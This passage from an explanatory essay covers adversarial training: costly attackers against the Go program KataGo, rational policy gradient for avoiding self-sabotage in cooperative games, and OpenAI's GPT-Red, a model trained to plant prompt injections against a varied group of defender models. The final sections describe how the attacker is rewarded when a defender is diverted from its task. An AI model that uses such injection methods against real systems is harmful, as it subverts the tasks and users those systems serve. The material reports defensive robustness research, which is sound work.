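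The tests were too narrow to settle the question. All nine attackers in the iterated defence descended from one cyclic attacker, so the defender mostly saw variations of one idea. Wu's positions made up less than 1% of KataGo's games. A better test would use many attackers with separate origins, but the original attacker took 2,223 V100 days to train. Twenty such attackers would take 44,460 days, more than the estimated 41,511 for the whole May 2024 network.

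Policy-space response oracles would also require a lot of computation. Training against varied opponents may not be enough on its own, since the much weaker *Street Fighter* agents trained that way still lost to new exploiters. The evidence so far fits a slow reduction in the number of workable attacks better than a solved or hopeless problem.

### Cooperative games

In Go, an adversary can make its victim lose only by winning, so it has to find a real mistake. But when the players share a reward, an adversary trained to lower its partner's score can simply not help, and the partner learns nothing. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025).

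Suppose two partners each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. One of them, the adversary, also has a third option that gives both players -1 whatever the partner does. If the adversary aims only to hurt its partner, it always takes the third option, and the partner can't improve its score by changing its policy.

Lauffer and colleagues require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a partner could follow. If $v$ is the victim's policy and $a$ the adversary's, the adversary solves

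$$\min_a\, u(v,a) \quad \text{subject to } a \in \mathrm{BR}(v') \text{ for some } v',$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(v')$ is the set of best responses to $v'$. The third option in the example is never a best response, so the rule excludes it. Against a victim that always goes left, the adversary goes right, which would suit a partner who also went right. The victim can now learn something useful. It ends up choosing each side half the time and earns at least 0.5 on average with any rational partner. In a zero-sum game the rule changes nothing, because the most damaging policy is already a best response to the victim.

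Checking this condition directly is difficult in large games, so the method, rational policy gradient, adds a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to do well with the manipulator, which keeps the adversary rational. The manipulator calculates how its own play affects the adversary's learning, and adjusts that play so that what the adversary learns next will work badly with the victim. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

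Lauffer and colleagues report that this prevents self-sabotage, finds mistakes in finished agents and trains agents that cope better with unfamiliar partners. The guarantee in the example covers only rational partners. An agent trained this way has had no practice with partners who are confused or who want it to fail.

### Attack and defence between language models

OpenAI has applied the same idea to language models at a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in something a model reads to divert it from its task. This model is trained together with a varied group of defender models.

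In each training episode, the system gives the defender a task and gives the attacker a goal and a place to put its text. The attacker can try out drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. It gets no reward if automatic checks find that it changed anything a real attacker could not have reached. Otherwise, it earns a reward if the defender fails. The defender has to both resist the attack and finish its original task to earn a reward, so it can't succeed by refusing to work. Both models then learn from the result.

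AlphaStar's league used a population mainly to give its main agents varied attackers. Wallace and colleagues instead trained an attacker against a varied group of defenders. An attacker trained against only one defender could learn that model's quirks, whereas training against a group teaches it to probe each new model for weaknesses. They report that the attacker also worked in settings and against models that it had not met in training. This makes it a more useful source of training data than the attackers trained against KataGo, most of which did much worse against programs other than their targets.

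In a comparison of models trained against different attackers, self-play also improved the defenders' average robustness on held-out tests in which the attack came directly from the user. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it called its most robust model yet against prompt injections. The run used about as much computation as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs on finished language models, so it avoided the shortage of attacks that had limited the Go experiments.

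This is better evidence of generalisation than a high score against the training attacker, but passing a held-out test is easier than resisting a new attacker trained against the finished model. For example, OpenAI had used weaker versions of GPT-Red in training each main model since GPT-5.2, yet GPT-Red still found successful attacks on every GPT-5 model before GPT-5.6. The equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would use a stronger attacker than the one it trained with. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved" and intend to keep training stronger attackers and defenders.
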